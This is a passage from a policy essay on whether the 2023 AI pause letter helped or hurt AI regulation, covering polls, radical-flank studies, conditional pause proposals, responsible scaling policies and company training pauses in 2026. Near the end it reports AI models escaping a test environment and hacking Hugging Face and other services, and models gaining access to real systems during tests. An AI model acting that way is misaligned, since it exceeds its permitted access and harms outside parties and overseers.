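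There is even less evidence that public pressure made laboratories replace real safety work with appearances. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling highly capable AI in May 2024, which a company worried mainly about looking safe would not have done. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", which was a complaint about commercial pressure.

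### What political capital did anyone spend?

The clearest evidence that the call caused the backlash would be an official refusing a meeting, a favour or a vote because the person asking had supported the pause. None of the opponents described here gave that reason. But an official who stops returning calls leaves no record, so there could be cases that outsiders don't know about.

Clark (2025), who has spent years talking to governments, offers some indirect evidence in *Import AI 410*. He imagines a senior policymaker who is dealing with a war, rising prices and terrorist plots when an earnest young person arrives to say that "something akin to god is coming in two years". People with such views, he writes, often don't recognise "how completely crazy they sound". This suggests they were losing some goodwill, but Clark attributes the loss to talk about the end of the world, which would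 sound just as strange from someone who had never asked for a pause.

Clark's account also shows that passing a new law uses up legislators' political capital. They have to take staff away from other problems and cash in "innumerable political chips" to build a coalition, while companies fight them and critics on both sides attack the result. If the law works, they have prevented a disaster that most people never expected. No member of Congress had to use up political capital on the pause in 2023, because it never came to a vote. The Future of Life Institute and the signatories used up some of their own reputation, and the UK and US governments could take up AI safety afterwards without endorsing a halt.

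Clark has compared the problem of timing to a traders' saying, quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. A trader who is right too early can go broke before anyone agrees. The people who warned about AI in 2023 did not run out of political influence in the same way. Seventeen months after the pause letter, a group that had publicly warned of extinction had helped to get a bill on catastrophic risk through both houses of the legislature in California, where most of the industry is based.

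SB 1047 took far more resources than the letter, and its supporters lost. Yet in September 2025 Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 was considerably weaker than SB 1047 and left out the liability provisions that investors had fought hardest. The opponents had tired of the fight too. In December 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reported that Casado, who had recently helped defeat SB 1047, was tired of seeing venture capitalists take the lead on regulation.

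## Did the letter make AI risk a mainstream policy concern?

The pause letter did not bring about a pause, but its organisers believe it achieved something more useful. In a September 2023 press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had found that Americans would rather slow AI down. If the letter caused even a modest part of this, it may have helped later restrictions more than any backlash hurt them.

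### The organisers' case

Stuart Russell suggested that the letter had made governments pay attention to AI risk. He had once imagined aliens emailing humanity to warn that they were coming and getting an out-of-office reply. After the pause letter, he wrote in the press release, humanity and its governments "returned to the office and, finally, read the email". Yoshua Bengio praised governments for their openness to dialogue. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had supported the letter to let the world know how many experts were afraid, and he found the response "mindblowing". Gary Marcus, however, complained of talk and photo opportunities, and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

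Six months later, in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), added three achievements to the list: President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. He admitted that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He didn't say outright that the letter had caused any of the three. The AI Act, which he thought was perhaps the most significant, would be the hardest to credit to the letter, because the European Commission had proposed the law nearly two years before the letter.

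Max Tegmark's claim is narrower and easier to defend. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". He said his key goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

He had said much the same in April, so this was not just hindsight. China Daily (2023) quotes him then as saying that a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". The letter had been public for only about three weeks, though it was already fairly clear that no laboratory would stop.

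### What the signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories for *Why They're Worried*, asking what they had hoped for. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They found that "almost none" had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one.

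Some wanted to make it easier for companies to be careful. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was trying to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would be happy if the public paid more attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed".

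Many of them did not agree with much of the letter either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the director of research at a university AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that such famous names would attract attention. One person had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect an apocalypse, and many were more worried about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

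Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, and the two deliberately contacted extra signatories from their own university. They also did most of their interviews in late April and May, when the letter was famous and a pause looked unlikely, so signatories may have exaggerated their earlier doubts that one would happen. They would have had less obvious reason to falsely claim that they disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

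So for most of these signatories, the companies' refusal to pause was not a failure. But anyone who took the letter as proof that tens of thousands of people feared a catastrophe was mistaken, and a legislator who found this out would have some reason to discount the next letter. The signatories would lose trust for requesting a pause that they didn't expect and, in some cases, didn't want, rather than for raising a false alarm.

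Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, made a similar complaint in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had damaged their credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had a commercial interest in building large models, but he was also describing his own reaction, which is some evidence that the organisers did lose credibility with people like him. Axios itself concluded that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

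### Which officials mentioned the letter?

A few officials said the letter had influenced governments, most clearly in Europe. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act published a reply to the institute's letter. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed serious political attention. The twelve included both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act and came from parties ranging from the Greens to the conservative right.

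They also committed to writing rules into the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI. Both happened within about a year, although Britain hosted the summit and may well have done so without prompting from Brussels.

This is the best evidence that the letter affected policy, but the twelve also gave other reasons. They wrote that the public's sudden access to powerful AI and the speed at which it was improving had made them reflect on their work. One of the two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that politicians needed to focus on the issue. At least one other signal had come just before, when a separate group of prominent AI experts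 asked the EU to widen its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023).

Other governments had started work too. The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) notes that China had published draft rules for generative AI the week before, and that the Biden administration was asking the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Officials seldom produce such documents in two weeks, so most of this work must have begun before the letter.

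On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and in July seven companies made voluntary commitments there on testing and security. The White House did not mention the letter in its official accounts of either event. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

The first big Senate hearing on the new models came on 16 May. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), one of the three witnesses was Marcus, who had supported the letter, and the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, entered a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised it. The proposed pause also came up, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

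But in their opening remarks the senators gave different reasons for the hearing. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said they could not have held it a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal played an AI clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and must not repeat the mistake.

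Blumenthal then quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he added, which he called his own biggest nightmare. Seven weeks after the letter reached the press, the senator chairing the hearing still thought a warning about extinction might be about jobs. Marcus had to point out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear.

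The extinction statement left less room for this confusion. As Goudarzi (2023) reported on 30 May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for any specific action, so AI company leaders could sign without promising to stop developing AI.

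Politicians found this sentence, which made no demand, easier to use than the pause letter. The two leaders who did most to put catastrophic risk on the agenda quoted it instead of the letter. Von der Leyen did so in her annual address to the European Parliament in September, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, did so in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit.

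The March letter may have made the May statement possible by showing that eminent scientists could sign a public warning about AI and keep their reputations. That would fit Tegmark's account of people who had been afraid to speak. But several of the most important signatories of the May statement had already talked publicly about the danger. Altman had said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", a remark Tegmark (2023) quoted to the Senate that autumn in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*.

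Biden signed his AI executive order on 30 October 2023. Two days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Neither document mentions the pause letter. This is only weak evidence that the letter had no influence, because governments rarely credit campaigners in formal texts.

Tegmark had submitted his statement to the Senate less than a week before Biden's order, for a forum organised by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. His introduction described the letter and complained that many headlines had missed that the institute never asked for a pause on AI in general. By then he was asking for other measures: licences for the most capable models, registration of large purchases of computing hardware, a federal regulator, and liability for developers. Schumer's guests held a wide range of views,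 and Marc Andreessen took part in the same session, so the invitation was not an endorsement, but it does show that organising the letter had not stopped senators from consulting Tegmark.

### What else could explain the attention?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The letter reached the press on 29 March, and news of Hinton's resignation from Google broke on 1 May. Because these events all happened within about five months, comparing the politics before and after the letter cannot isolate its effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) treats the move from expert alarm in 2023 to new government institutions as a sign that fear of losing control of AI drives policy. That may be right, but the order of events alone can't establish it, and reasoning from that order would also credit the letter with the effects of ChatGPT's release.

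Swedish newspapers provide a rough check on the timing. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. The number began to climb steeply in January 2023, about two months before the letter, and rose most steeply for articles about short-term risks, such as biased systems. An article published on 18 February accused leading AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity.

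Long-term risk, which included extinction, was a core argument in only 11 of the 74 articles. Academics wrote most of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians wrote 14 articles and never made long-term risk their subject. If the letter had made extinction a normal subject for politicians anywhere, one might expect to see it in Sweden, where Tegmark grew up and the national media sometimes consult him. But 74 articles is a small number, and politicians can take a risk seriously without writing about it in a newspaper. Bruinsma and colleagues did not try to separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

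Hinton's resignation is a rival explanation for the attention to catastrophic risk in particular. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still had his job. A famous scientist who gives up a post to speak freely is persuasive, and his resignation was newsworthy even without the letter. It may have helped, though, that the subject was already in the papers.

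Other groups were also campaigning. In the week the letter came out, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged at the time that the momentum went "far beyond" its own efforts, though it later claimed to have started the conversation. Two and a half years after the letter, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credited people who fear superintelligence with helping to shape Biden's AI policy, but it credited the movement as a whole.

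Even without the letter, the Senate would almost certainly have held hearings and the White House a meeting in 2023, and the European Parliament would still have passed an AI Act in 2024. The letter more plausibly changed what politicians discussed. ChatGPT alone gave them reason to ask about cheating, fraud and jobs, but not about whether companies should stop. Altman might never have had to tell senators when he would train GPT-5 if a thousand well-known people had not just asked him to wait.

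### Public support for a pause in 2023

In early April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked over 20,000 American adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Between 58 and 61 percent supported it, depending on how the pollsters introduced the question, and about 20 percent opposed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports that 43 percent of people in a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

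Elsey and Moss (2023) found slightly less support in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a survey of 2,444 American adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They estimated that 51 percent would support a pause and 25 percent would oppose it, with most of the rest neutral. Both surveys found at least twice as many supporters as opponents.

The institute publicized numbers like these. In September, Tegmark told Albergotti that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. In an opinion piece for The Hill, the institute cited a finding that 86 percent of voters believed AI could cause a catastrophic event. That claim is easy to agree with, since even someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can say it could happen.

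None of these polls measures the letter's effect, because nobody had asked about a six-month pause before the institute proposed one. The Pew Research Center asked a broader question before and after the letter. In December 2022, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. This is a big change for eight months, but those months also included the release of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement, and many people's first experience of a chatbot.

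People could also tell a pollster that they supported a pause without giving anything up. They had heard little about what a pause would involve or what they might lose, and few would have changed their vote over the issue. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that the request made its supporters look ridiculous. It may have sounded extreme to investors and some legislators, but most of the public seems to have found it reasonable.

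### Can an extreme demand help moderates?

A legislator who would never vote for a pause may find it easier to support safety tests once others are demanding a pause. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect and have tested for it in other movements.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, identified with them more and supported them more.

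But the experiments found this effect for radical tactics, not for a radical agenda, meaning a demand for much bigger changes. The pause letter made a fairly radical demand using about the mildest tactic there is, so these experiments give little reason to think the letter helped moderates.

Research on policy positions is more encouraging for the letter's defenders. Simonovits (2017) found in *Centrist by Comparison* that people see a position as more centrist after encountering a more extreme one on the same side of the issue. By this logic, a proposal to license AI developers should have looked more moderate in April 2023, after the letter, than in February. Legislators could still vote against a bill they considered moderate.

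There is also evidence from a real campaign in Britain. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other news could have contributed. Again, it was mainly tactics that made the radical group radical.

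All three studies measured the opinions of ordinary people, but the argument about the pause letter is mostly about officials. Also, moderates benefit from the contrast only if the other demand looks extreme, and the polls suggest that about three in five Americans did not see a six-month pause that way.

Some officials and companies did present themselves as the sensible middle. The twelve European legislators rejected the letter's alarmism and proposed binding rules in the same statement. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said that the era of AI could not be another era of "move fast and break things", then added that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation, either". She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. But IBM had favoured that approach for years, so the letter at most gave her a convenient position to contrast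 it with.

Responsible scaling policies are easier to connect to the letter. When Beth Barnes's team set out the idea in September 2023, they hoped it would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. They could hardly have pitched it that way if nobody had been asking for a moratorium.

### Leicht's objection

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, which would stop companies from adding the computing power they need to train larger models. In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that such a demand would not help more moderate proposals, because "there are no friendly moderates" for it to help.

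Leicht explains that a radical flank needs a moderate wing that shares its broad goals but prefers milder measures. The data-centre bill appealed to the left of the Democratic Party and to some populist Republicans, such as Hawley, who expressed sympathy with the concerns behind it. Moderate Democrats did not offer a milder version. Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill's premise, and within hours critics were calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other politicians to join in, because denouncing the moratorium is an easy way to show that they are not against technology or growth.

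Leicht also doubts that the radicals would get what they want if moderates did borrow their ideas. Radical climate activists are usually glad when moderates pass almost anything that cuts emissions, but Leicht thinks a watered-down AI pause could be worse than none. An American moratorium without an international treaty might just move the chips, money and researchers to countries with less democratic control. He also expects moderates to adopt the radicals' worries about jobs, which voters care about, and leave out catastrophic risk.

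Leicht cites no experiments, and the reactions of a few senators just after a bill appears are limited evidence. He also opposes a pause because he thinks the present course of AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. And he concedes that good policies generally have bad ones close to them and can look moderate in comparison. His own plan starts with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then adds independent assessment of AI companies. Someone who fears catastrophe could see this plan as the friendly, moderate alternative he says does not exist, though Leicht would no doubt reply that the moratorium makes it harder to win support for the plan.

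His first argument fits 2023 much less well. The twelve European legislators shared some of the institute's concerns but wanted softer measures, which nearly matches his definition of a friendly moderate. In Washington, AI was not yet associated with either party's fringe. Blumenthal called the Senate's approach "deeply and broadly bipartisan", and his Republican partner was Josh Hawley, whose sympathy, by Leicht's account, now marks an idea as populist. Barnes and her colleagues feared catastrophe as much as many signatories did, and they offered companies a way to prepare for it without stopping at once.

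Some of the moderates privately held more radical views. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe complained of meeting too many people who thought stopping progress towards AGI would be great, but who publicly supported only what seemed feasible so that others would take them seriously. They considered this dishonest. It also means that people who wanted a halt were available to promote milder measures, and could point to the letter when accused of asking for too much.

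Leicht's second argument is stronger for 2023. Many people who responded to the letter cared mainly about issues other than catastrophic risk. Blumenthal worried most about unemployment, and Swedish commentators wrote far more about short-term harms than about extinction. But the two most prominent results of that year still addressed catastrophic risk. Biden's order made companies report on training runs far larger than GPT-4's, and the countries at Bletchley focused on the most capable models.

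The letter's defenders still have to show that these measures came about partly because they looked moderate next to a pause. Much of this moderate approach existed before anyone proposed a pause. Barnes's team had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, and the letter quoted OpenAI as saying that independent review might be needed.

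## Should advocates have waited for clearer signs of danger?

People who feared advanced AI in March 2023 could demand a halt, keep quiet, or try to get developers and governments to agree in advance on what would make them stop. Supporters of this third option, a conditional pause, hoped to avoid the trade-off behind the timing objection. Nobody would have to stop work over a model that could do little harm, and people would have settled how to respond to a dangerous model before one arrived. Several developers adopted similar policies within months of the pause letter, so there are now three years of evidence on how the idea works in practice.

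### From a failed test to a halt

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a full procedure in September 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the result and stop work on similar models as well.
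4. The developer guards the model against theft and escape, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

In the weakest version of the plan only public pressure holds developers to it, and in the strongest the law does. Developers could also sign an agreement with one another, or all use the same auditor. (Rival companies that agree to stop work may be breaking antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett considered an especially important obstacle.)

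A conditional pause depends on which test results would trigger it. In the debate that Ben West hosted that autumn, the contributor who preferred this approach gave an example based on the replication tests that Barnes's team had run on GPT-4. A developer would have to stop once its model could do 80 percent of the subtasks with 80 percent reliability, and could continue only after showing that the model would not cause the harm in question. A model that completed each of ten steps 80 percent of the time would complete all ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time, so the rule leaves some margin for error. That margin shrinks if the model can notice and retry failed steps. GPT-4 probably would not have triggered a pause, because it got stuck even on single tasks such as a phishing campaign.

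Alaga and Schuett wanted the threshold for a halt to be high, because a halt is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They did not propose thresholds of their own and left open how to meet both aims. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The word "sufficiently" lets people agree while picturing very different models, so the result does not establish a consensus on when to pause.

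### Why a conditional pause looked easier to get

One contributor to the 2023 debate thought a conditional pause would meet less resistance because it asks nobody to give up anything they are already doing. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, even if they disagree about whether anyone is close to building one. Support should also grow with the evidence, so a pause that begins later might last longer. The contributor admitted that a conditional rule gives companies more details to manipulate.

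Holden Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon and kept roughly the same approach. He would have preferred a worldwide pause that covered new chips and better training methods as well as larger models, and that might have lasted for decades, perhaps with small steps forward between halts. He didn't think he could build a coalition for that, whereas scaling policies might also win over people who expected safety research to keep up and people who cared most about staying ahead of China. People who agreed to stop under specified conditions could still hold that other conditions might justify stopping too.

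Karnofsky saw a risk that governments would treat the companies' policies as enough. But he argued that if politicians wanted stricter rules, those policies would serve as a minimum. If politicians did not, the industry's own standards would at least include a promise to pause, which he thought would be a major benefit.

### The case for starting early

David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, objected that governments cannot produce an agreement when they suddenly need one. Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene. Nuclear arms talks between just two countries take years to begin and another three or four to finish. Even if a legislature passed a bill immediately, it might not take effect for months or years. Manheim had proposed a pause that would begin two years later, and he did not mind if it was conditional. He mainly wanted negotiations to start at once. Advocates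 can therefore call early for a pause that starts later, though the Future of Life Institute had asked for an immediate one.

The institute objected to waiting because people may recognise the danger too late. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that even the careful companies were experimenting until their experiments became "manifestly dangerous, and only then considering a pause". He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over the edge of a cliff. He also argued that caution was in the industry's own interest, because the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident had effectively stopped the growth of American nuclear power and a similar disaster could do the same to AI.

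A conditional pause is meant to stop development well before models become dangerous. This works only if testers can tell roughly where the danger begins. If they can't, they can set a very cautious trigger, such as a model passing any ten of the replication tasks, but this is more likely to stop a harmless model. A false alarm would then damage the testers' credibility instead of that of the people who signed the letter.

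Zvi and others argued in 2023 that pausing early would be practice for pausing later. A writer on LessWrong restated the argument in mid-2026, adding that many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and that one success would change their minds. The writer also doubted that anyone could stop the industry at the exact moment when stopping became important.

Readers of that post disagreed on both points. One argued that it was not obvious that Covid-19 had left the world readier for the next pandemic. Governments had now practised lockdowns, but many people judged the measures more harshly afterwards, and opponents had had years to organise. Another reader replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb most people's lives. That seems right, and it makes public resentment on the scale of the lockdowns unlikely, though a pause would certainly affect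 investors. A third thought there was about an even chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

The US government had just restricted Anthropic's newest models through export controls, which some readers took as evidence that it could act quickly when it wanted to. But the government had stopped companies from offering models to customers, which is easier to check than whether they are training new ones. Any agreement with China would also take longer.

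If advocates had said nothing until the danger was plain, they would have had no tests to detect it, no promises to hold companies to, and few officials who had thought about the subject. Most critics of the letter's timing did not recommend staying silent. Kelsey Piper, for instance, wanted outside audits immediately.

### Is it dishonest to ask for less than you want?

Leahy and Gabe criticized people who wanted a halt but publicly backed only milder measures, particularly supporters of responsible scaling policies. They called such silence about a halt lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends.

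Leahy and Gabe also described the practical harm of keeping quiet. When they called for a halt, people told them that they were a minority even among those who worried about AI, and companies used the same point against them. Barnes's team had presented scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Amodei had used them to make a moratorium look like an extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who kept quiet to seem reasonable therefore made a halt seem less reasonable, which gave the next person a stronger motive to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe told people who felt constrained by the Overton window that they were the ones setting its limits.

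Readers objected that "lying" was the wrong word. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. One reader also suggested that many of the people who stayed silent didn't think everything should stop, in which case Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for lying.

Karnofsky avoided the problem. He campaigned for scaling policies and also published his preference for a worldwide pause, partly because people had asked him to be explicit. This doesn't seem to have destroyed his influence, though a grant-maker risks less by being candid than a junior employee at an AI company does.

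Legislators need to know how many experts want a halt, and both sides of this dispute made that harder to find out. Counting names would have misled them, because some people who wanted a halt publicly supported something milder, while some of the pause letter's signatories told researchers that they had never wanted the pause.

### What happened to the promises

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

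The trigger that featured most in the debates of 2023, a model's ability to replicate autonomously, lasted about a year. Anthropic at first committed to adopting stricter safeguards if a model reached this threshold, but in October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of changes that the company chose the threshold while it was still working out which threats mattered, and later decided that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards.

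If this was right, a worldwide agreement in 2023 to halt at that threshold could have produced the kind of false alarm that critics feared from the letter. But a company that sets its own limits can also relax them as its models improve.

Anthropic had a better year in 2025. It did not have to hold back Claude Opus 4 that May, because it had finished the safeguards that its policy required, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build them. (In the same month it also narrowed the security standard, so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats in question did not depend on them.)

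In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original required the company to stop developing more advanced models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in keeping "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

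Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for future models. For example, RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.

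Anthropic's remaining reason counts most against waiting for evidence. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the result would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were unclear, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway, but had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

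Karnofsky had also expected that if politicians did not want strict rules, a promise to pause would at least survive in the industry's standards. But by early 2026 federal politicians showed little interest in such rules, and the first company to make the promise withdrew it, partly for that reason. Other parts of the policies did become law in California, New York and the European Union, which now require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

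Anthropic lost some trust over the rewrite. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises. Advocates who had backed scaling policies in 2023 because these were more achievable than a halt had also used political capital, and they achieved less with it than they expected.

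In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The other is when all its competitors with such models can show they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case Anthropic will match them. Stopping would hurt its competitive position relatively little in either situation. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in a close race with careless rivals, when stopping would hurt its position much more and the danger may be greatest.

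### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI came closer to the kind of conditional pause people had imagined in 2023. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework, first published in 2023, required. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra met the "critical" threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

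OpenAI ran a test, found that it might have crossed a threshold set in advance, and held back work, a delay its competitors would have welcomed. But OpenAI judged the results itself, and unlike Alaga and Schuett's plan, its framework did not require anyone else to slow down.

Other halts that summer followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. Anthropic's models had also gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained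 that the company paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Aguirre's image of the cliff fits these episodes fairly well, because the companies stopped after their models had broken into other people's systems, although the result was a security breach and not a catastrophe. Anthropic had acted earlier on a related problem. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and it found faults in more than a tenth of those in use. Anthropic suspects that the freeze prevented worse incidents.

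| When | Developer | What prompted it | What it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks | Changes to those tasks, for about a month |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned runs for longer |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | A threshold in its own framework | Development of Astra |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Its models' access to real systems | Riskier training tasks, for several weeks |
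| November 2026 | Anthropic | A decision to raise its own standards | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks |

According to the companies, only the Astra slowdown came from a threshold written down in advance. No incident prompted the November delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time.

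Companies evidently can stop, which many people doubted in 2023, and Anthropic did so more than once after it had withdrawn its promise. But when a halt is left to one company's discretion, competitors have no reason to expect it or to join in. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic also called for a coordinated mechanism that outsiders could verify, and more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build one.

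### Clark's dilemma

Advocates who wanted laws faced the same choice about timing as the companies. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Clark wrote that he had until then supported measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, such as outside testing, better security at laboratories and closer monitoring of the economy. But he was increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. If so, he thought these measures were "almost certainly not" enough.

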